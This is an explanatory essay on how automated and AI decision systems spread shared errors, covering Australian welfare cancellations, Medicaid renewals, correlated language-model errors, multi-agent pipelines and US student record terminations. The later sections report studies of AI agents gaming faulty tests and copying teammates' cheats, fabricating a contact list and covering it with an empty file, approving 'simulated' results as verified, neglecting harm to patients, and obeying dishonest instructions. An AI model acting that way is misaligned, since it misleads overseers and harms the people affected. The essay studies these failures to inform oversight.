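DEWR told the Ombudsman that it was maintaining the pause on persistent-failure cancellations manually, so the pause still depended on staff. In February 2025, seven months into the pause, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their next failure might end their payment.

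Section 42AM had a different fault, which also followed a change to the rules around it. In December 2020 the government introduced a short grace period before a payment goes on hold. The four weeks to reconnect should have started when the person received notice of what to do, but the software counted from the notice of the original failure, which left people two days short. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* dates the discovery to September 2024, when staff were making other changes to the system.

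DEWR argues that many of these people may have lost nothing, because its earlier data showed that a large majority of those who did not reconnect reported having a job three months later. That is reasonable for the group as a whole, but a deadline that falls two days early harms the people who would have got in touch in those two days, and they are the most likely to have still needed the money.

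### Repayment, and a safeguard never set up

By December 2025, 604 of the 964 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445. The Ombudsman found the process unfair. DEWR first decided from its own files whether a person had lost out. People it turned down, and people with further losses such as late fees, then had to produce evidence about events up to three years earlier. DEWR's first letter did not tell people when the cancellation had happened.

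DEWR accepted all the recommendations addressed to it in both reports, and Services Australia accepted those addressed to it in the first. A wider compensation scheme began inviting people to claim in October 2026. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* now says that people will usually need only a written statement to claim the payments they missed.

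The Act that introduced the discretion also required DEWR's secretary, its most senior official, to establish a Digital Protections Framework. The framework was to set legal safeguards for people using digital employment services, covering natural justice, bias, privacy and accessibility, and to require reasonable steps to check the quality of automated processes. DEWR drafted it in 2022 and 2023, then delayed it to keep it consistent with the government-wide rules that followed the Robodebt inquiry. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have made the framework and revised it later. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses in late October, four and a half years after the Act.

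The Ombudsman thought proper safeguards of this kind could have reduced the risk of the error. But they might not have been enough, because DEWR said its draft mainly put existing protections into law, and the existing checks had missed the problem.

DEWR is restarting the penalties in stages, as its secretary, Simon Duggan, set out in August 2026 in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. On 26 October it resumed payment suspensions for people who refuse work and cancellations under section 42AM, the latter with corrected dates and clearer notices. DEWR expects to resume the remaining penalties, including cancellations for persistent failures, in early 2027, once officers are in place to consider each person's circumstances.

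Engineers can correct a date in the code, but only someone who knows about the person's life can exercise a discretion properly. The Ombudsman found that the records providers passed to Services Australia were often minimal and generic. From July to September 2024, 61% of Services Australia's findings that someone could not meet the requirements relied on information the person had only just disclosed. An agent that worked only from the file would miss whatever the person had not yet told anyone, even if it could weigh the person's circumstances.

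### A household test for an individual right

In the United States, eligible children lost health cover in 2023 because software applied the right kind of eligibility test to households instead of individuals. Medicaid insures people on low incomes, and the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) covers children in families with somewhat higher incomes. States run both programs under federal rules. When cover is due for renewal, the state must first try to renew it automatically using information it already has. Federal regulations require a separate decision for each person, whether or not others in the household qualify (American Medical Association, *State Advocacy Update*, 2023).

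Many states' systems tested the household instead. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2023), if a system could not renew one member automatically, it renewed nobody. The family then had to return a form or other information, and if it did not, everyone lost cover, including members whose eligibility the state had already confirmed.

Suppose a mother and her two children live on an income that is too high for an adult to qualify for health insurance but low enough for a child. The state should renew the children's insurance and send a form only for the mother's. Under the household test, one form covers all three, and if it goes to an old address, they all lose their insurance. The error mostly affected children because income limits are generally higher for them.

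For most of the pandemic, states kept almost everyone enrolled in Medicaid in return for extra federal money, so a faulty renewal rarely made anyone lose their cover. The error became far more harmful when states began removing people again in 2023. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, discovered the error that August. On 30 August it wrote to every state, requiring them to report by 13 September whether their systems complied.

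On 21 September the federal government announced that nearly 500,000 people would regain their cover. According to the American Hospital Association (2023), 30 states had reported the fault and paused removals for the people affected. That count includes Washington, D.C. (HFMA, *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*). Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated that the error had affected more than 100,000 people, Becker's reported.

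These early estimates covered only this one fault, and the total did not include Texas. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families, automatic renewals in Texas were "barely happening at all", and the state had already ended cover for 500,000 to 750,000 children.

The states paused removals within about three weeks of the letter, although CMS expected some of them to need several months to repair their software, according to America's Essential Hospitals. CMS had given them a strong reason to act quickly by threatening further action against any that did not. DEWR had no regulator setting it a deadline, and the Ombudsman did not know about the problem for the first 14 months after the lawyers' warning.

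### Catching a target that goes out of date

A test before launch could have caught the Medicaid error with just one family in which the children qualify and the mother does not. Once the states correct the unit, it stays correct until the law changes.

The Australian cancellation rule would have passed any such test in 2018, and its record would have looked better every year after that. Ordinary software testing can even help preserve a rule like this, because engineers rerun their old tests after every change to make sure they haven't broken anything. A test that checked for "no reasonable excuse, payment cancelled" would have kept passing after April 2022, and would have failed only if somebody had corrected the software.

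The Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions, quoted in the first report, recommends starting tests from the legislation, repeating them whenever an agency modifies the system, and monitoring continuously. In April 2022 the law changed but nobody modified the system, so an agency that retested only after changing its software would have had no reason to test then.

One remedy is to link each rule in the software to the legal provision it implements, along with the wording it relies on and some test cases. An invented register for the cancellation rule might look like this:

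| Version of section 42AF(2) | Wording | Test case | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 8 April 2022 | "must" | Third failure, no reasonable excuse; missed the morning appointment but came that afternoon | Cancel or reduce the payment, as the penalty rules direct |
| From 8 April 2022 | "may" | The same person | An officer decides whether a penalty is appropriate |

When Parliament amends a section, the register lists every rule that depends on it. Someone then works out the required results again under the new wording, and engineers rerun the tests. If nobody has done this by the day the amendment takes effect, the rule stops issuing penalties.

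The link alone would probably not have protected the 964 people. DEWR knew that the section had changed but believed that its process could stay the same, so its staff might well have marked an alert "no action needed". The test case is harder to dismiss because someone has to write down what should happen to the person who came in the afternoon. Under "may", an officer decides, and the software had no step for that. It would be safer for someone outside the team that requested the amendment to write the test case, since that team had already made up its mind.

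A register of statutes would also have missed the fault in section 42AM, which appeared when the government added a grace period to the process. The register would need to include policy changes and court rulings as well, because a ruling can change what a provision means without changing its wording.

Prompts for language-model agents need the same links, because a prompt that paraphrases a statute goes out of date when the statute changes. An office could instead tell its agents to look up the current text each time. They might then recognise that the word "may" signals a discretion, but they might also exercise that discretion themselves. The Ombudsman's guide advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating a discretion, because Australian courts have not settled whether a person must always exercise it.

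## Why copies of one system make the same mistake

An office with a correct, up-to-date rule can still get cases wrong if whoever applies the rule misreads it. Suppose 200 officers decide 500 cases each, and each officer has an independent 5% chance of misreading one rule in a way that makes all 500 decisions wrong. On average, ten officers misread it, and the office makes 5,000 wrong decisions out of 100,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically differs from the average, is about 1,540. The chance of more than 10,000 wrong decisions is only about one in 900.

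Suppose a fleet of agents decides the same 100,000 cases, and the model they all run on has a 5% chance of the same misreading. The expected number of wrong decisions is still 5,000, but there is a 95% chance that the fleet makes none and a 5% chance that it gets all 100,000 cases wrong.

The officers' mistakes are also easier to notice, because two neighbours in the same circumstances may get different answers and ask why. Copies of one system would give both neighbours the same wrong answer.

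Real officers are not fully independent. They take the same training course and use the same manual, so if one misreads a rule, others are more likely to. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when everyone is wrong together. If *n* people or systems make errors with correlation *r*, the number of independent opinions they are worth is:

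*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A hundred checkers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are therefore worth about 3.3 independent ones. Adding more checkers hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, which is also about 3.3 here. For the office with 200 deciders and 100,000 cases, the formula gives:

| Correlation between deciders' errors | Independent deciders they are worth | Standard deviation of wrong decisions |
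|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1,540 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 5,100 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 12,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 21,800 |

The expected number of wrong decisions is 5,000 in every row. Even a correlation of 0.05, which a misleading paragraph in the manual might produce, more than triples the standard deviation.

A *shared error* is a mistake that all copies make because they have the same target, model or data. Copies of a fixed rule are in the bottom row of the table. Copies of a language model are usually a little higher, because its output is partly random and its answers to the same question can differ. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from one model. At those correlations, the formula gives any number of copies the value of fewer than two independent opinions, and at 0.97 barely more than one.

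### Different models, similar mistakes

An office could buy models from several companies and hope that they fail on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different such models are. It used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the study looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

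On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On the larger leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

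*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. The measure is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of that accuracy would agree. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this.

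*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to the case of the misread rule. The study gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice legal questions, each with four options and one right answer. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly.

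Some of these failures came from gaps the models shared. Only one of the 15 correctly answered a question about a 2024 ruling by Colombia's Constitutional Court. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to the ruling being too recent for the training data. The models had no internet access, and an agent that could look up the ruling would probably do better. But a group of agents without that access would apply the old law in every case, much as the Australian software did after April 2022.

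Models can fail on the same questions even when there are no multiple-choice options to tempt them all with the same wrong answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave a pool of models a set of graduate-level science questions again without the options, and all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them, more than when the options were there. This is evidence that multiple-choice questions do not exaggerate the problem.

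Chen also tested 67 models on 330 open-ended mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, so no vote among the models could have produced the right answer to those problems. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of about 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number of problems, but the result suggests that the formula above, which uses only correlations between pairs, can make a group of models look safer than it is.

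### What agreement between models is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly unanimous agreement among nine models from seven companies indicates that their answer is right. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer for each pair.

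The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. If an office closed 10,000 claims on unanimous votes like these, about 900 closures would be wrong, compared with about two if the judges were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

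Kohli estimated that a panel of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three sets of sentences, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison may favor people somewhat, because the human votes came from the same 100 people whose majority defined the right answer. Even so, the human panels were far from fully independent.

An office might instead use the second model as a checker. The first model proposes to close a claim, and the second approves or objects. The check fails when both accept the same false statement, such as "this claimant has moved abroad". Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If the two models accept a false statement with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, they both accept it with probability

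*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false statements and their errors are independent, both will accept the same 1% of false statements. With a correlation of 0.36, the average for models from the same family in one of the paper's tests, both accept 4.2%. Models from different families had an average correlation of 0.26, which lowers the figure to 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower it to 2.0%.

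So in this example, accuracy matters more than buying from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues found results consistent with this when they tested pairs drawn from 15 models, mainly by reading the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced how often both accepted false statements from 9.8% to 8.9% with one reading method, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

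The same paper describes a way to detect shared errors without knowing the correct answers. An office could ask both models whether a claimant still lives in the country and, separately, whether the claimant has moved away. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. In the models' written answers, this kind of check exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors. It cannot detect an error when both models answer both questions wrongly, because those answers don't contradict each other.

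Other results are more favourable to mixed groups. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check labels on products sold online. Its 21 judging set-ups were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was still more accurate than any single judge. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) selected groups of five models whose writing differed most in how it was put together. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of similar ability. Choosing models this way therefore seems worthwhile, but it removed only about a tenth of the errors.

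These studies all cover models that misread a question or lack a fact. A wrong target is a harder problem because the error is in the instruction. If the invented benefits office gave its definition of "moved away" to five models from five companies, all five could apply it perfectly and select the same 7,920 claims for closure, even though those claimants are still at home. A useful checker needs information that the first system did not have, such as the wording of the statute or a recent letter from the claimant. A weaker model with that information could catch an error that the best model would miss without it.

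### When everyone relies on the same system

Before researchers measured these shared errors, economists and computer scientists had studied *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this can make decisions worse overall even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

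In the paper's model, two firms each hire one candidate, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose gets the second name on the same list, along with any mistakes in that list. Making its own list would have given it an independent ranking. Under the model's assumptions, when two equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list is on average a better choice than the second.

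When two firms can use the same hiring algorithm, at some levels of accuracy each does best by using it whatever the other does, yet together they hire worse candidates than if both had used their own judgement. This loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on it in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

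The theorem does not apply directly to a benefits office, because the office does not compete for claimants, but a fresh opinion is still valuable there. If a claimant asks the office to reconsider and it runs the same model on the same file, the second decision adds almost nothing to the first.

Sharing one system can also concentrate harm on particular people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied people who get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. Their measure divides the actual share of such people by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. Suppose three public bodies each wrongly refuse 10% of the same million applicants. If the refusals are unrelated, about 1,000 people are refused by all three. If the bodies share a system and refuse the same people, the number is 100,000, and the measure is 100. Each body's error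 rate is 10% in both cases, so none could detect the difference from its own figures.

Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made systems more likely to fail the same people. Sharing a general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it to each task. A shared supplier is therefore a reason to measure how often systems fail the same people, but it does not prove that they often do.

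Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those people were probably poor candidates, so not all of these rejections were errors. But even with different models, applicants had far fewer than 20 independent chances.

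### Discretion, doubt and refusal

A human officer can notice that a rule does not fit the person in front of them, perhaps because of something the person has just disclosed, as in many of the Australian penalty cases. The officer can then use discretion if the law allows it, or ask a manager whether the instruction is right.

Doubt is useful partly because it varies from one officer to the next. Suppose each of 200 officers has a 2% chance of objecting to a bad instruction. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one objects is about 98%. If 200 copies of one system each have the same 2% chance of objecting but all react in the same way, the chance that at least one objects is still 2%.

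This estimate is generous to the officers, because people who share a manager may all keep quiet, and an objection helps only if someone acts on it. Robodebt, for example, went ahead despite the lawyers' doubts. The estimate somewhat underrates the fleet, because its copies see different files and an unusual one might prompt a question. That question could help stop the mistake only if the office had given its agents a way to raise it and someone to read it.

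People also refuse instructions that they think are wrong. Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature in 2025. Participants delegated tasks in which they could earn more by cheating, such as reporting a die roll that determined their payment. Machine agents carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did. Explicitly prohibiting cheating in the particular task reduced it but usually did not end it.

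People also asked for more cheating when they could set a general goal, such as favouring profit over accuracy, than when they had to spell out what the machine should do. Similarly, a benefits manager who would never write "close the claims of people who are still entitled" might be comfortable writing "maximise savings" and leaving the agents to work out how.

Agents can refuse too, but copies of one model share the same training, so if one fails to refuse, the others may fail as well. Tieman and Markou cite a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and refusals were rare.

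The experiments by Köbis and colleagues probably overstate how much human refusal would help with a mis-specified target, because participants could see that the instructions were dishonest. An officer who reads that a missing return journey means a claimant has left the country may see nothing wrong with that rule. To object, the officer would have to know the legal test or something about the claimant.

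### What uniformity is worth

There is a good case for making every decision the same way. In the office with 200 officers, about 5,000 people get a wrong decision because of who happened to open their file. That is unfair even if the total barely changes from year to year. When the fleet reads the rule correctly, as it does 95% of the time, none of these people gets a wrong decision.

Variation between officers also favours people who can keep trying. In a benefits office, a claimant with time and a good adviser can reapply and hope for a different officer, while one who is ill or short of money may have to accept the first answer. Kim and colleagues found something similar in their simulated job market. When firms ranked candidates at random, someone who applied for 30 jobs was about seven times as likely to be hired as someone who applied for one. When all the firms used the same model,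 they were only about twice as likely. The applicants who found work also got jobs they liked better on average, because a candidate the model ranked highly received several offers and could choose between them.

Uniformity also makes an error easier to repair. An office with ten mistaken officers has to find all ten, retrain them and work out which of their cases to reopen. If the office uses agents that share one prompt, it can correct that prompt and change every later decision. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that, in machine learning generally, improving a shared component benefits everyone who uses it. But a faulty repair spreads just as widely, and correcting the prompt does not return money that people have already lost.

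Language models are less uniform than fixed rules. If a model's repeated answers have a correlation of only 0.53, two identical claimants could get different decisions, as they could from separate officers. Yet a thousand copies of the model would still be worth fewer than two independent opinions.

An office that uses one system for its decisions can still check them independently. For example, it could ask a few officers to decide a random sample of cases from the statute and the evidence, without seeing the system's answers. This makes a shared error that affects many cases easy to find. In the invented office, where about 80% of closures are wrong, ten properly checked closures would almost certainly include several mistakes. Rarer errors take far more work to find. If one decision in a thousand is wrong, the officers would have to check about 3,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of finding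 at least one mistake.

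## How a wrong instruction passes from one agent or agency to the next

Each agent in the invented benefits office handled a whole claim. Suppose the office now divides the work among a team of agents. It keeps the instruction to close the claims of people who have "moved away", and its faulty definition of "moved away". One claimant is a mother who went abroad in August and came home two weeks later on a ferry that sends no passenger list.

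| Agent | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The instruction and the definition | Sets three tasks: find departures, look for returns, close the remaining claims |
| First worker | "Find departures" | Reports that she left on 3 August |
| Second worker | Her name and the date | Finds no return journey and adds her to the list for closure |
| Third worker | The list for closure | Opens her file, which contains last week's letter from her children's school, and stops the payment |
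| Checker | The instruction and the workers' results | Confirms the departure, the missing return and the closure, and approves |
| Reporter | The checker's approvals | Writes to the manager that every closure passed the check |

Only the third worker sees evidence that she is at home, but its task doesn't mention where anyone lives, because the planner dropped the words "moved away" when it divided up the work. If the worker had seen those words, it might have asked a question. The checker compares the work with the instruction, as the office told it to, and finds that they match.

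Such a check can look effective while leaving most of the wrong closures in place. Suppose the workers also make 500 mistakes of their own, closing claims even though the records show a return, and the checker catches 450 of them. The office sees a check that catches 90% of the workers' errors, but the share of closures that are wrong falls only from 80.8% (8,420 of 10,420) to 79.9% (7,970 of 9,970). A checker working from the statute would have had to ask where the mother's home is.

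### From the first error to the visible failure

In what Reid and colleagues call a cascading reliability failure, one agent makes an error and the next accepts it as valid input, often with wider consequences at each step. They name three conditions that make this more likely. Agents that hand over work in free text have more ways to make an error sound plausible. Agents built on the same model share blind spots. Agents also tend to lose track of the overall task, so an error can pass through the whole team unchecked.

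The proposed remedies include forms with fixed fields for each handover and a check of the final result against the user's original request. The check would catch a planner's mistake in passing on the request, but it would not help the mother, because the office's request was already wrong when the planner received it.

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how often later agents repair an earlier agent's mistake. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answered it after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic gave the final answer. Three models filled these roles in eight combinations, on 673 questions. The planner's error rate was the strongest predictor of failure. Barrak reports repair rates of 1.3% to 10% for executors and 2.7% to 5.2% for critics, but it is unclear whether these are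 percentages of the wrong answers or of all answers.

Other figures in the paper suggest that later agents corrected more errors than a repair rate of a few per cent implies. Planners gave a wrong answer in 901 of 5,384 cases, and the final answer was wrong in about 690, so later agents must have corrected at least 23% of the planners' errors. But each of these agents saw the original question, an advantage the benefits team lacks. The question itself was also sound, and only the answers were wrong. The models are now one or two years old.

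In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, which were mostly answering research questions, to find the first error that led to each failure. In the larger of their two collections of runs, this error typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. Across all 95 runs, a median of five recorded steps separated the error from the visible failure. Commonly, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, and an agent then acted on it.

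In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure. Agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one checker noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Detection didn't help much either. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. No response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but was still based on the same false belief.

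These figures probably make agents look worse at correcting themselves than they are. The sample contains only failed runs, so it excludes any in which a team caught its error and went on to succeed. A language model annotated the runs, and nobody has yet checked its records against a human annotator's. In runs that already had human labels of the decisive mistake, the model placed the first error within one step of the label 59% of the time.

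Only four of the failed runs started from a defective brief, while 40 began with a bad decision and 25 with an invented fact or result. The closest parallel to the benefits team is the ten runs in which a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted task, so the agents worked on a question nobody had asked. In 44 runs, a checker approved something it should have rejected. Six of those 44 began with a faulty handover, after which a checker could approve a correct solution to the wrong task.

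Wang and colleagues also assessed which remedies could have addressed each error. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of them, although nobody reran the tasks to test this. Restoring the agents to a saved earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have repeated it. Similarly, a benefits office that restored last week's copy of its system would restore any wrong instruction in that copy.

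An error can also look more convincing as it passes from step to step. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that confused a client with a near-duplicate in its first step. The second step fetched the wrong person's profile, and the third applied risk rules to it. Each step passed its own validation, and the operators took several days to notice. This is one practitioner's account of an unnamed system, but a benefits office could easily make the same mistake with two claimants who share a name and a birthday.

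Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025 an OpenAI model, o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of pointing out that there was no list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

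### Leaving the problem to another agent

People in groups sometimes fail to act because each assumes someone else will, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of AI agents do the same. In the main task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to work with, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100.

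The agents had conflicting goals: catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

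In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a managing agent divided it among eight programming agents that used the same model and could not talk to one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. So an office can't predict how a team will do on a task from the model's record alone or from the team's result on another task.

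To find the cause, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part, and when they saw harm they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Across the five models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher on safety than a team. Controlling for the three behaviours reduced the difference to about four points, which was no longer statistically significant. These behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

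Adding reviewers, as many offices would, did not reliably close the gap when Srinivasan and colleagues tested it. They tried dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, each with and without explicit instructions to check safety. A group chat partly closed the gap with some models.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out what safety required of the whole system, and to make one agent responsible for achieving it, with authority to change anyone's work. Appointing this safety lead restored the testing and repair that teams had neglected. The document hardly affected testing or repair, but it seemed to make agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. In a separate test on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead also helped. All the agents were Anthropic models, so the results may not hold for other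 models.

The agents in this study knew the right safety goal from the start, so the study is about agents neglecting a sound target. A benefits office could use the same arrangement by making one agent responsible for whether claimants are entitled to their money. But that agent's document would have to set out the legal test. If it repeated the office's wrong definition of moving away, the agent would enforce the error across the whole team.

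### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents can also learn bad methods from each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model. The agents wrote programs, but one test for each program expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

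Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the tests, including the faulty test. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents copied cheats even after a reviewer had rejected them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better when the record had not already marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it had an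 "accepted" label.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the label experiments because, apart from planting the one cheater, Vaid did not control which agents had cheating neighbours.

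The cheating did not always spread. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

The faulty test resembles a mis-specified target because an agent can pass it only by giving a wrong answer. But the agents that cheated broke an explicit rule, whereas the benefits team followed every rule. Vaid's results are more relevant to an office that lets agents learn from a shared log. If one agent gets claims closed by writing to out-of-date addresses, and those claims appear in the log as "resolved", other agents may copy the method.

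### The student record terminations of 2025

Government agencies can pass on errors in similar ways without AI agents. In spring 2025 the US government terminated the records of thousands of foreign students after matching their names against a police index. Between 10 and 20 federal employees did the matching with help from contractors, using batch searches and spreadsheets.

The records were in the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS), which tracks foreign students. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs the system. Andre Watson, whose DHS division carried out the search, explained it to a judge at a hearing recorded in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025). Officials called the effort the "Student Criminal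 Alien Initiative", but Watson said there was no written description of it.

Over two to three weeks, staff ran just under 1.3 million names through the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a police database. They found more than 16,000 records and narrowed these to about 6,400 after checking whether each belonged to the right person. DHS then sent the names in batches to the State Department, which issues visas.

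One batch shows how the instruction widened as it passed between agencies. On 1 April, DHS sent State 735 names for "review and any action deemed appropriate". State replied the next afternoon with two lists. The first contained students with valid visas, and State asked how DHS wanted it to prioritise revoking them. The second contained students with no valid visa to revoke, so State asked DHS to terminate their SEVIS status. Fifteen minutes later, a DHS official wrote: "Please terminate everyone in SEVIS."

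The State Department's reason was poor even for the second list. A visa lets someone enter the United States, but a student's right to remain depends on a separate legal status, which can continue after the visa expires. Akshar Patel, the student who brought the case, had entered on a tourist visa and lawfully changed to student status before that visa expired.

The police index also did not reliably show who had committed a crime, because it included people who were arrested but never charged, people whose cases were dismissed, and missing persons. Patel was in it because of a reckless driving citation for speeding. His entry recorded that the case had been dismissed, and he had already told government agencies about the case at least twice.

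Under the regulations, a student can lose status after a conviction for a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than a year, or on certain other grounds such as unauthorised work. Mansi Reddy Bushireddy's entry in the index was for a shoplifting charge and was marked "DISMISSED". The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* in her case, of 18 March 2026, records that ICE did not dispute that it had treated her appearance in the index as a failure to maintain her status. The judge found nothing in the file to justify doing so.

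DHS checked its matches for mistaken identity and corrected 23 false ones. Like the checker in the benefits team, it confirmed that staff had found the right people. Nothing in the hearing or the ruling shows that anyone then asked whether the law allowed DHS to terminate those people's records.

The computer form made the error look more official. SEVIS has a drop-down list of reasons for a termination, and staff chose one that recorded a failure to maintain status. The government's lawyer accepted that this was not necessarily the right choice and guessed that staff had picked it because it came with a space to type in the police match. Bushireddy's university then passed the reason on to her. The drop-down list is a fixed field, which Reid and colleagues recommend for handovers, but here it led staff to record a name in an index as a finding that a student had broken the terms of her stay.

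A government witness in Bushireddy's case estimated that the government itself had started about 5,500 terminations between January and early May 2025, compared with about six in all of 2024. The rulings concern individual students, so they do not show how many of the 5,500 had a conviction that would have justified termination.

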